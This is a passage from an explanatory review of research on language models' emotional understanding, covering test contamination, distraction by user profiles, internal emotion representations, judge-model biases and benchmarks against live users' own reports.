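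| Change one fact that matters and leave the other words alone | Same answer as before | Answer changes only if the new fact is a familiar cue | Answer changes to fit |
| Examine the model's internal activity | No general emotion concepts needed | General emotion concepts | Emotion concepts that depend on how the person sees the event |

The evidence counts most clearly against recall as the main explanation. Between association and reasoning, it favours association, at least for the models of 2024 and 2025. Their answers reflect a great deal of information about how people usually feel, but irrelevant facts can change those answers. Larger models show some signs of reasoning, though none is conclusive.

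### Can models recite psychological tests?

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four questionnaires that people fill in about themselves: the Big Five Inventory (personality), the Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad (traits such as narcissism). The table shows the five tasks, with results averaged over the four questionnaires. GPT-5 had the best or joint best result on every task.

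| Task | Baseline | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the real item; higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Fill in an item's missing key word (success rate) | – | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Name the trait that an item measures (F1) | 0.20 with five traits | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| State how many points each answer earns (average error; lower is better) | 1.60 on a five-point scale | 0.44 | 0.01 |
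| Choose the answer that earns a requested score (average error; lower is better) | 1.73 on a five-point scale | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The first baseline is the similarity between an item and a short definition of the trait it measures. The others come from random guessing.

Han and colleagues conclude that the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire show strong contamination, but I think the results support a narrower conclusion. When asked to write out an item, the average model came no closer to the real one than a generic definition did, although GPT-5 and a few others did clearly better. A model could do the last three tasks without having seen the questionnaire. Anyone who knows what extraversion is can tell that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures it, and that agreeing should lower the score. Models can sometimes guess missing words too. On the Portrait Values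 Questionnaire, even models near the bottom of the ranking filled in about 41% of them.

These questionnaires are only indirect evidence about emotion tests. None of the four measures emotional understanding, and none has right answers. A model that has memorized the Big Five Inventory can produce whatever personality profile a prompt requests, whereas a model that has memorized the STEU would score higher. Models have also probably seen the STEU less often than the two questionnaires with the strongest signs of contamination, which, according to Han and colleagues, are the most available online and the most used in AI research.

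Cheating is also harder to define on the STEU. A model that was trained on descriptions of Roseman's theory, the source of the answer key, and applies it to Alfonso and his unpleasant supervisor is doing what the test requires of people. The clearest sign of contamination would be a model reproducing Alfonso's story from the question's number alone. Nobody seems to have published a check of this kind for the STEU or EmoBench.

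*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, the exam that Paech compared with EQ-Bench, lowered six models' accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 in law and in ethics. This gives some idea of how much contamination can raise scores on a test with right answers. If it raised the models' scores on the five emotional intelligence tests that Schlegel and colleagues used by the same 7 points, their average would fall from 81% to 74% without it, still well above the new participants' 62%. Models have also done well on newly written scenes and on a test with a private answer key, so recall probably explains only a small part of their scores.

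Answering reworded questions correctly does not prove understanding either. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) examined MNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Three indicators of contamination had no association with how well models held up on altered questions. For the three most robust models, the questions that held up best were ones a model could solve from the second sentence alone. An emotion test could have a similar flaw if the correct answer stands out from the other options. Always choosing the most common answer scores very low on EmoBench's understanding questions, which rules out that shortcut but not subtler ones.

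### What happens when the model knows about the user?

In one STEU question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is joy. Whether the person asking the question is rich or poor doesn't affect how Kevin feels. *The Personalization Trap*, a 2025 study by Amazon researchers, tested whether 15 models would ignore such facts.

The researchers took 30 user profiles and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. In one pair, the advantaged user is a historian with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university and a restored Georgian townhouse. The disadvantaged user teaches at three community colleges and sells plasma to pay for library loans. The model received the profile before the question, as a chatbot with memory receives stored facts about its user.

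The researchers first had human annotators look for questions whose answers might reasonably differ from person to person. They removed nine of the 42 questions, so each of the remaining 33 is worth about three percentage points.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged profile | Disadvantaged profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.8% | 64.4% | 62.3% |
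| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The other six models changed by less than five points in either direction.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 30 questions correctly without a profile, but an average of 26.4 with an advantaged profile and 25.5 with a disadvantaged one. Llama 3.2 90B dropped from 28 to 21.4 and 20.5, respectively. These are large drops, caused by information that a reader should ignore. Both models still did far better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the profiles only partly disrupted their understanding.

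The researchers report statistically significant changes for 11 of the 15 models, but some of these are tiny, so the size of a change is a better guide than its significance. For example, Phi-4-mini's drop from 54.55% to 54.08% with an advantaged profile counts as significant, although it amounts to about a sixth of one question.

The small models that held steady or improved are harder to interpret. Part of the difference arises because a model with more right answers can lose more of them. If a profile changed five answers at random, a model that had 30 right would lose about 4.4 questions on average, while one that had 21 right would lose about 2.7, because more of its changes would fall on answers that were already wrong. But this cannot explain why GPT-OSS 20B gained two questions. Ministral's figures are also inconsistent. The main table implies that it answered 24 of the 33 questions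 correctly without a profile, while an appendix that seems to cover all 42 implies only 21.

The written reasoning of some models offers a better explanation. The researchers had two other models classify each error, and human annotators settled the disagreements. DeepSeek-R1's use of the profile was the main problem in 93% of its errors with advantaged profiles and 71% with disadvantaged ones. For GPT-OSS 20B, the figures were 2% and 4%. In this pair, DeepSeek-R1 lost points, while GPT-OSS 20B, which mostly left the profile out of its reasoning, did not.

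### Bias or distraction?

The study's title suggests that models misjudge emotions because of who the user is, but the gap between the two kinds of profile, though real for several models, is small. It is about one question for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little under two for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. In a second experiment, the researchers combined three options each for age, gender, religion and race into 81 short profiles. Most effects were one to five points, and their direction varied between models. Adding single facts about income, education or disability made no significant difference to the three models they tested.

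Most of the loss for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two older Llama models came from having any profile at all, and another experiment suggests why. The researchers placed unrelated material before each STEU question, using an exchange about a long document or an earlier chat with someone else. GPT-OSS 20B, which had gained from the profiles, fell from 64% to 41% with the document exchange and to 44% with the chat. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 69% to 53% and 44%. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the two starting scores seem to come from different numbers of questions. But the drops are large and the added text was unrelated to Kevin or the user, so they look more like general distraction than a biased theory of how poor people feel.

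Errors caused by irrelevant details are still a problem for the view that models reason about the person. A model that inferred Kevin's feeling from his promotion would not need to consider the user's townhouse. Association explains the errors more easily, since every phrase in the prompt can influence which emotion word is most likely. But nobody gave the same profiles to human test-takers, who might also get a question or two wrong.

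Training also seems to reduce the weakness. The researchers trained two small models on about 500 pairs of better and worse answers to questions unrelated to emotion, in which the better answer ignored an irrelevant profile. Gemma 2 2B's score on the STEU with profiles rose from 53.3% to 63.7%, while Qwen3 1.7B's barely moved (59.1% to 60.3%). Gemma also improved by 6.7 points on MMLU, so it may simply have become better at answering questions in general. All 15 models in the main experiment date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be less easily distracted.

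### An emotion map from odd-one-out choices

Altering the questions shows when a model's answers fail, but not what knowledge produces them. One way to study that knowledge is to avoid emotion words, because a model that labels a video "fear" may only be repeating a label it learned in training. In a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December 2026, Du Changde, He Huiguang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed models three short videos at a time and had them pick the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two.

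Zhao Guangli (2026) reports in *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?"), a Chinese newspaper article on the study, that the researchers used 2,180 videos that evoke different emotions. They gave the videos to models that can process video, and descriptions of them to text-only models. From more than 12 million choices, they calculated 30 dimensions for each kind of model, placing videos that the model treats as similar close together. They also collected about 30,000 choices from 100 volunteers and compared them with the choices of 17 models.

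The resulting maps correlated with people's ratings of the same videos on 34 emotion categories and 14 continuous scales, such as pleasantness. Videos ranging from amusing to frightening formed a smooth progression, according to Xinhua's *Researchers find multimodal large language models spontaneously form human-like "emotion maps"* (2026). The researchers also had brain scans of people watching the videos. In regions involved in social thinking, the video models' dimensions predicted brain activity at least as well as human emotion ratings did. The link remained after the researchers controlled for visual content, movement and general meaning.

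This is strong evidence against recall, because the models can hardly have memorised answers for the roughly 1.7 billion ways to choose three videos from 2,180. It does not show whether they are reasoning or relying on association, though. To pick the odd one out from two frightening videos and a funny one, a model needs to know only what such videos usually make viewers feel. It does not have to consider an individual's preference, like Amy's, that could turn good news into bad.

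In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found a similar map inside text models. Its structure held across eight datasets in five languages, so it does not depend on particular English words. Such structure is not very surprising, because similar emotions appear in similar contexts in human writing.

### Does changing the appraisal change the emotion?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether models reason from appraisals. The researchers gave ten open models, all small by current standards, short event descriptions from crowd-enVENT and asked them to choose the writer's emotion from 13 labels. The models were right at least 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for human readers. The researchers then analysed only the texts that each model had labelled correctly.

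The researchers first looked for where in the model the answer forms. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the emotion from the activations at each layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the classifier improved until about layer 10 and then levelled off. The other nine models showed a similar pattern.

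To check that these layers matter, the researchers copied activations from one story into the model's processing of another story with a different emotion. Copying the output of attention, the mechanism that gathers information from earlier words, changed the answer to the first story's emotion most often around layers 9 to 11. When the task was to name the first word of a text, the final layers mattered most, so layers 9 to 11 are not the most important for every task. Around layer 9, the model also begins to focus on emotionally important words in the story. That is consistent with reasoning about the person, but equally consistent with looking for words like "died".

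The most relevant experiment changed the model's internal representation of an appraisal. For each appraisal, such as how far someone else caused the event, the researchers found the direction in the activations that best predicted the writers' ratings. They removed the part that overlapped with the other appraisals and added what was left to the activations:

x ← x + β z / ‖z‖

Here x is the list of activations, z is the direction for one appraisal with the overlap removed, ‖z‖ is the length of z, and β sets how strongly to push. A negative β lowers the appraisal.

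At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the answers changed much as appraisal theory predicts:

- Raising "someone else caused it" produced more answers of anger, and lowering it produced more guilt.
- Raising pleasantness produced more joy and pride, and lowering it produced more sadness, guilt and anger.

The same change had no sensible effect in early layers and no effect at all in late ones.

This result fits the view that the model infers the emotion through appraisals, but it also has a simpler explanation. Tak and colleagues removed each appraisal's overlap with the other appraisals, but not its overlap with the emotions. If the direction for pleasantness points partly towards "joy", adding it could directly make the model more likely to answer "joy", even if the model had not judged whether the event was pleasant. They acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model.

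A test that raised two appraisals together, pleasantness and other people's responsibility, might have helped, but the paper's text reports more pride and no joy, while the chart's caption reports more joy. Joy would make more sense, since pride usually goes with one's own achievements. The appraisal experiments also used only the smallest of the ten models. The evidence from larger models comes mostly from text, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 changed their ratings after researchers swapped one person's reasoning for another's.

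### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Anthropic studied a large model, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, in much more detail in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector" for each word, a direction in the activations that represents a concept such as "sad" or "desperate". They stress that these vectors do not imply that the model feels anything.

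They then checked whether the vectors respond to meaning or only to emotional words. When a user wrote that their dog had died that morning, the "sad" vector was strongly active, though the message did not name the emotion. The 12 messages of this kind are weak evidence of reasoning, because many texts mention a dog's death and sadness together. Some of the messages also contain obvious cues, such as "I want to scream".

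A more demanding test used a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and wants help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, and the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. If the model relied only on simple word association, it would respond in much the same way to both messages, since the words are cheerful and only one digit differs. The model must have combined the number with information it had learned about the drug.

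But the user is not terrified, and apparently doesn't know that there is any danger. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vector's activity as the model's assessment of the situation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Claude can work out what an event means, but provides little evidence about whether it can work out what the event means to someone with a different view of it. EmoBench tests this second ability with Susan's mother, who does not know about the job offer.

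Other experiments examined whether the model keeps track of who feels what. Each of 16 short texts described two people feeling different emotions. When a later sentence mentioned one of them again, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. In dialogues, the model also represented the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, and this worked the same way whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or two unnamed characters. These results go beyond a general link between events and feelings, but the 16 texts stated the emotions outright, so the model only had to retain them.

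The researchers also showed that adding an emotion vector to the activations changes what Claude writes and does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which is mainly about whether models have emotions of their own, gives a reason not to treat this as proof of real understanding. Human writing contains a rich structure of relations among emotions, and a model trained to predict text may inherit it. Changing part of that structure would affect the output simply because the model uses it to predict the next word, so we would expect the same result if the model had only learned associations.

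Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a representation that keeps a character's emotion active throughout a conversation, even when the character hides it. A classifier trained on invented dialogues identified hidden emotions 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the passages it responded to most had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. This failure is only weak evidence against reasoning, because a language model can infer a character's emotion from the earlier text whenever it is needed.

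## Do good test scores carry over to real conversation?

Good test scores probably carry over only in part, though few researchers have checked. In the closest thing to a direct test, models found at most a quarter of the emotions that people reported while chatting with an AI. Models do much better on vignettes, but the two tasks differ in so many ways that the cause of the gap is unclear from the scores alone.

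### What a vignette supplies

In the STEU question about Alfonso, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the correct answer is relief. A real chatbot user in Alfonso's position might write something like this invented message: "My supervisor's last day is Friday and I've been roped into doing the card. Can you write two or three nice lines?"

The message contains the event but not what Alfonso wanted. In the test, the reader could infer from "unpleasant to work for" that he would be glad to see the supervisor go. Without those words, relief is only one reasonable guess. He might be sorry to lose a good boss, or feel nothing but annoyance at having to do the card.

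Vignette writers pick out the facts that matter, but a chat user mentions whatever the task needs, and the fact that would explain the feeling may come up ten messages later or never. Feelings also change during a conversation. Alfonso may be relieved on Friday and anxious on Monday, when he learns that he has to cover the supervisor's work. He may also mislead the model by writing that the whole team will miss her, because he would rather not criticise his boss to a chatbot his employer provides.

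One advantage of conversation is that the model can reply with a question. "What was she like to work for?" would probably recover the missing fact. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model detects the need for this question.

### Recognising an emotion and writing one

In a conversation, a model also has to put what it has understood into words. *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) tested whether models that recognise emotions well can also write text that conveys a chosen emotion.

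The transcripts came from ten-second clips of YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews. Each transcript already had one of seven labels: disappointment, disgust, confusion, contentment, joy, surprise or neutral. Five models first rewrote each transcript to remove the emotion, then rewrote the result to put the labelled emotion back without naming it. For 277 transcripts per model, five people chose the emotion they saw in the final text. The table gives macro F1 scores.

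| Model | Recognises the emotion in the original | Recognises the emotion people saw in the rewritten text | People see the intended emotion in the rewritten text | Recognises the intended emotion in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
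| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that understanding and writing are distinct abilities. Across the five models, the two recognition scores and the consistency score (the last column) correlated with one another at about 0.95 on average, while the writing score correlated with them at about 0.73.

This is weak evidence that the abilities are separate. The correlations come from a version of the scores that gives partial credit for similar emotions. With the plain F1 scores in the table, the two averages are about 0.97 and 0.89, a much smaller gap. Five models are also too few to measure a correlation well. An observed value of 0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.98. The two models that recognised emotions best also wrote them best.

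The first two columns matter more for real conversation. All five models recognised emotions much better in text that a model had rewritten to sound emotional than in what the speakers had said. Some of this gap may be because different people labelled the two sets of texts, but the rewritten versions also contain more obvious cues. In one clip, a reviewer describes a novel about a woman who kills and eats her ex-lovers, and adds "trust me this is a good book". The label was contentment. GPT-4.1 answered surprise for the original words and contentment for the rewritten version, which included phrases like "strangely satisfying". Test stories written by a model, or by someone trying to convey a particular emotion, may contain similar cues.

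The study is a limited guide to conversation because the speakers were reviewing things rather than confiding in anyone, and the models had to express an emotion themselves rather than respond to someone else's.

### Role-played conversations with a model as judge

EQ-Bench began as a test of rating emotions in a dialogue, but since its third version it has tested replies directly. In most scenarios, the model role-plays a conversation about a situation such as a parenting problem, a relationship conflict or tension at work. Before replying, it must describe what it and the others think and feel. In the remaining scenarios, it analyses a transcript.

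A second model, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, either grades each scenario against a list of criteria or compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario. The comparisons use eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight and whether the reply suitably validates or challenges the other person, and produce an Elo score, a relative rating like those used in chess. According to EQ-Bench's documentation, the comparisons distinguish between models much better than the grades do.

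This is closer to what a chatbot does than choosing one of four emotion words. But the scores depend on the judge, and research on model judges has found several biases:

- **Length.** Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, report that model judges favour longer responses. EQ-Bench shortens the transcripts before comparing them, but usually not before grading them.
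- **Order.** *Judging the Judges* covers 15 judge models and more than 150,000 evaluations. It found that the position of an answer affects the verdict by more than chance, and that the size of the effect varies with the judge and the task.
- **Self-preference.** Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far 20 models favour their own answers. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. This is a concern when a Claude model ranks other Claude models against their competitors, if the preference extends to related models.

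Model judges' rankings can also differ from people's. On RP-Bench, a community benchmark for role-play, the rankings from every judging method correlated negatively with the votes of 338 people (−0.31 to −0.07). With only 20 models, these correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. The voters also seem to have favored engaging role-play, which is different from emotional understanding, so the result doesn't show that EQ-Bench's judge scores empathy incorrectly.

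More fundamentally, no judge can check a role-played conversation against a real person's feelings. A reply can sound perceptive and still be wrong about the user. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, researchers hid emotion words that Reddit users had written about themselves and asked models to fill them in. Experts preferred GPT-4o's word to the writer's own about half the time. Some of the model's words may have been better descriptions, but even an unbiased judge who sees only the text can't know which word was true of the writer.

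### Adding faces and voices

Text leaves out tone of voice and facial expression, which people often use to tell when someone doesn't mean what they say. *EmoBench-M*, from a different team than EmoBench, has 13 tasks that use video, audio and text. Of 27 models, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored highest with 70.5, followed by GPT-5.2 with 66.5. Random guessing would score 25.4.

Gemini scored 80.0 on humour, sarcasm and laughter, 69.3 on recognising emotions in single clips and 62.3 on conversations. The conversation score is low mostly because of one task, naming both the emotion and the speaker's intention, on which every model scored below 20%. Without it, Gemini's average for conversations would be about 75.

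The test is probably easier than real life because of how the researchers chose the clips. Three graduate students labelled each clip, and the researchers kept it only if the majority label matched the original one. This removes mistakes from the answer key, but also many clips of people who seem to feel one thing and actually feel another.

*EmoBench-M* is mostly about emotion recognition. *MME-Emotion*, a benchmark that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, also tests whether a model can reason about what triggered the emotion, which is closer to emotional inference. It has over 6,000 video clips and eight tasks. The best results among 20 models were 39.3% for recognition and 56.0% for reasoning. The reasoning score is harder to interpret because AI agents help assess the reasoning, so some of the doubts about model judges apply to it too.

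### What live users say they feel

To find out whether a model understands the person it is talking to, researchers need to ask that person. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this in *AttuneBench*. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with chatbots on randomly assigned topics, such as debt, siblings or dating. They could tag any turn with one or more of 20 emotion words, and reviewed their tags afterwards. Eleven newer models then read each conversation turn by turn, without seeing what came next, and predicted the tags.

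The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.141, and they found 16% to 25% of the emotions users tagged. If every turn had one tag and the model guessed one word at random, F1 would be about 0.05, so the models did better than chance, but not by much.

The word list explains some of this. It comes from a standard mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), and has no word for sadness, relief, disappointment or gratitude, so Alfonso could not have recorded his relief. It also includes both "scared" and "afraid", so a model could understand a user and still choose the wrong word. Lubrano and colleagues therefore also calculated a score with partial credit for words that are similarly pleasant and energetic, but the best model reached only 0.278.

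Near-synonyms are therefore not the main cause of the low scores. Timing is a likelier cause, because tagging was optional and people don't record every feeling they have. If a user is irritated for three turns but tags only the first, a model that predicts irritation on all three may lose marks for two correct predictions.

Some of the other results are also relevant:

- With partial credit, the models scored 0.195 on the 40 conversations that left users feeling more negative, and 0.287 on the 71 that left them feeling more positive. They were therefore least accurate in the conversations where a misreading could matter most.
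- They scored 0.202 for participants with a mental health diagnosis and 0.310 for the others. All 11 models showed this gap, but only five participants had a diagnosis, so it may reflect those individuals.
- Giving a model the user's starting mood and psychological profile did not improve the overall score of most models.
- Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a user would prefer, at 65% against 50% by chance. But it was worst at predicting how users would answer yes-or-no questions about the behaviour they wanted, such as whether the reply should ask a follow-up question.

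The last result suggests that understanding what a user wants from a reply involves more than one skill. Ten of the 11 models had almost the same F1 score for emotions (0.133 to 0.141), so the study can't show how emotional inference relates to that understanding or whether models with higher scores on vignettes do better with live users.

*AttuneBench* also used a model judge, Mistral Large, to rate the replies that each model drafted. Its ratings correlated at no more than 0.25 with any of the measures based on users' own answers. A very high correlation was unlikely because these measures cover different things, but a model judge's ratings still seem to be a poor substitute for asking users.

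The sample has only 200 conversations, and three people supplied 128 of them. Some participants said they had described past events as if they were happening now. The evidence on how well people would do is also thin. In a pilot, three annotators read seven of the conversations, and their accuracy at predicting users' preferences ranged from about chance to better than the best model's.

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) also compared an AI's judgments with users' own reports. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two five-minute conversations with a humanoid robot that used GPT-4. One program read their faces while GPT-4 analysed what they said. Many users looked serious even when they reported positive feelings, so the language analysis was more reliable than face reading.

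This fits the earlier evidence that faces are a weak guide to feelings, but it is less informative about GPT-4's ability to infer emotions. The researchers had told GPT-4 to steer each conversation towards a particular emotion, such as surprise or disgust, and that target may have influenced which emotion it then said the user felt.

### The missing comparison

These two studies appear to be the only recent ones that compare a model's reading of a live conversation with the user's own report. Neither measures how much less accurate a model is in a conversation than on a vignette. Researchers would need the same episode in both forms to measure that.

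A user could talk to the model about something that had just happened. At a few points, the user would privately write down what they felt and why, and the model would record its guess without showing it. Afterwards, the user would write a short account of the episode, including what they had wanted, as CAREBench's writers did, and the model would infer the user's feelings from it in a fresh session. If the model did well on the account but badly in the conversation, the gap would show how much it depends on having the facts selected for it.

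Human readers would have to do both tasks too, for comparison. It would also help if, in half of the conversations, the model could ask the user one question before guessing. It would probably guess right if it asked Alfonso what his supervisor was like, but not if it asked how big the card was.
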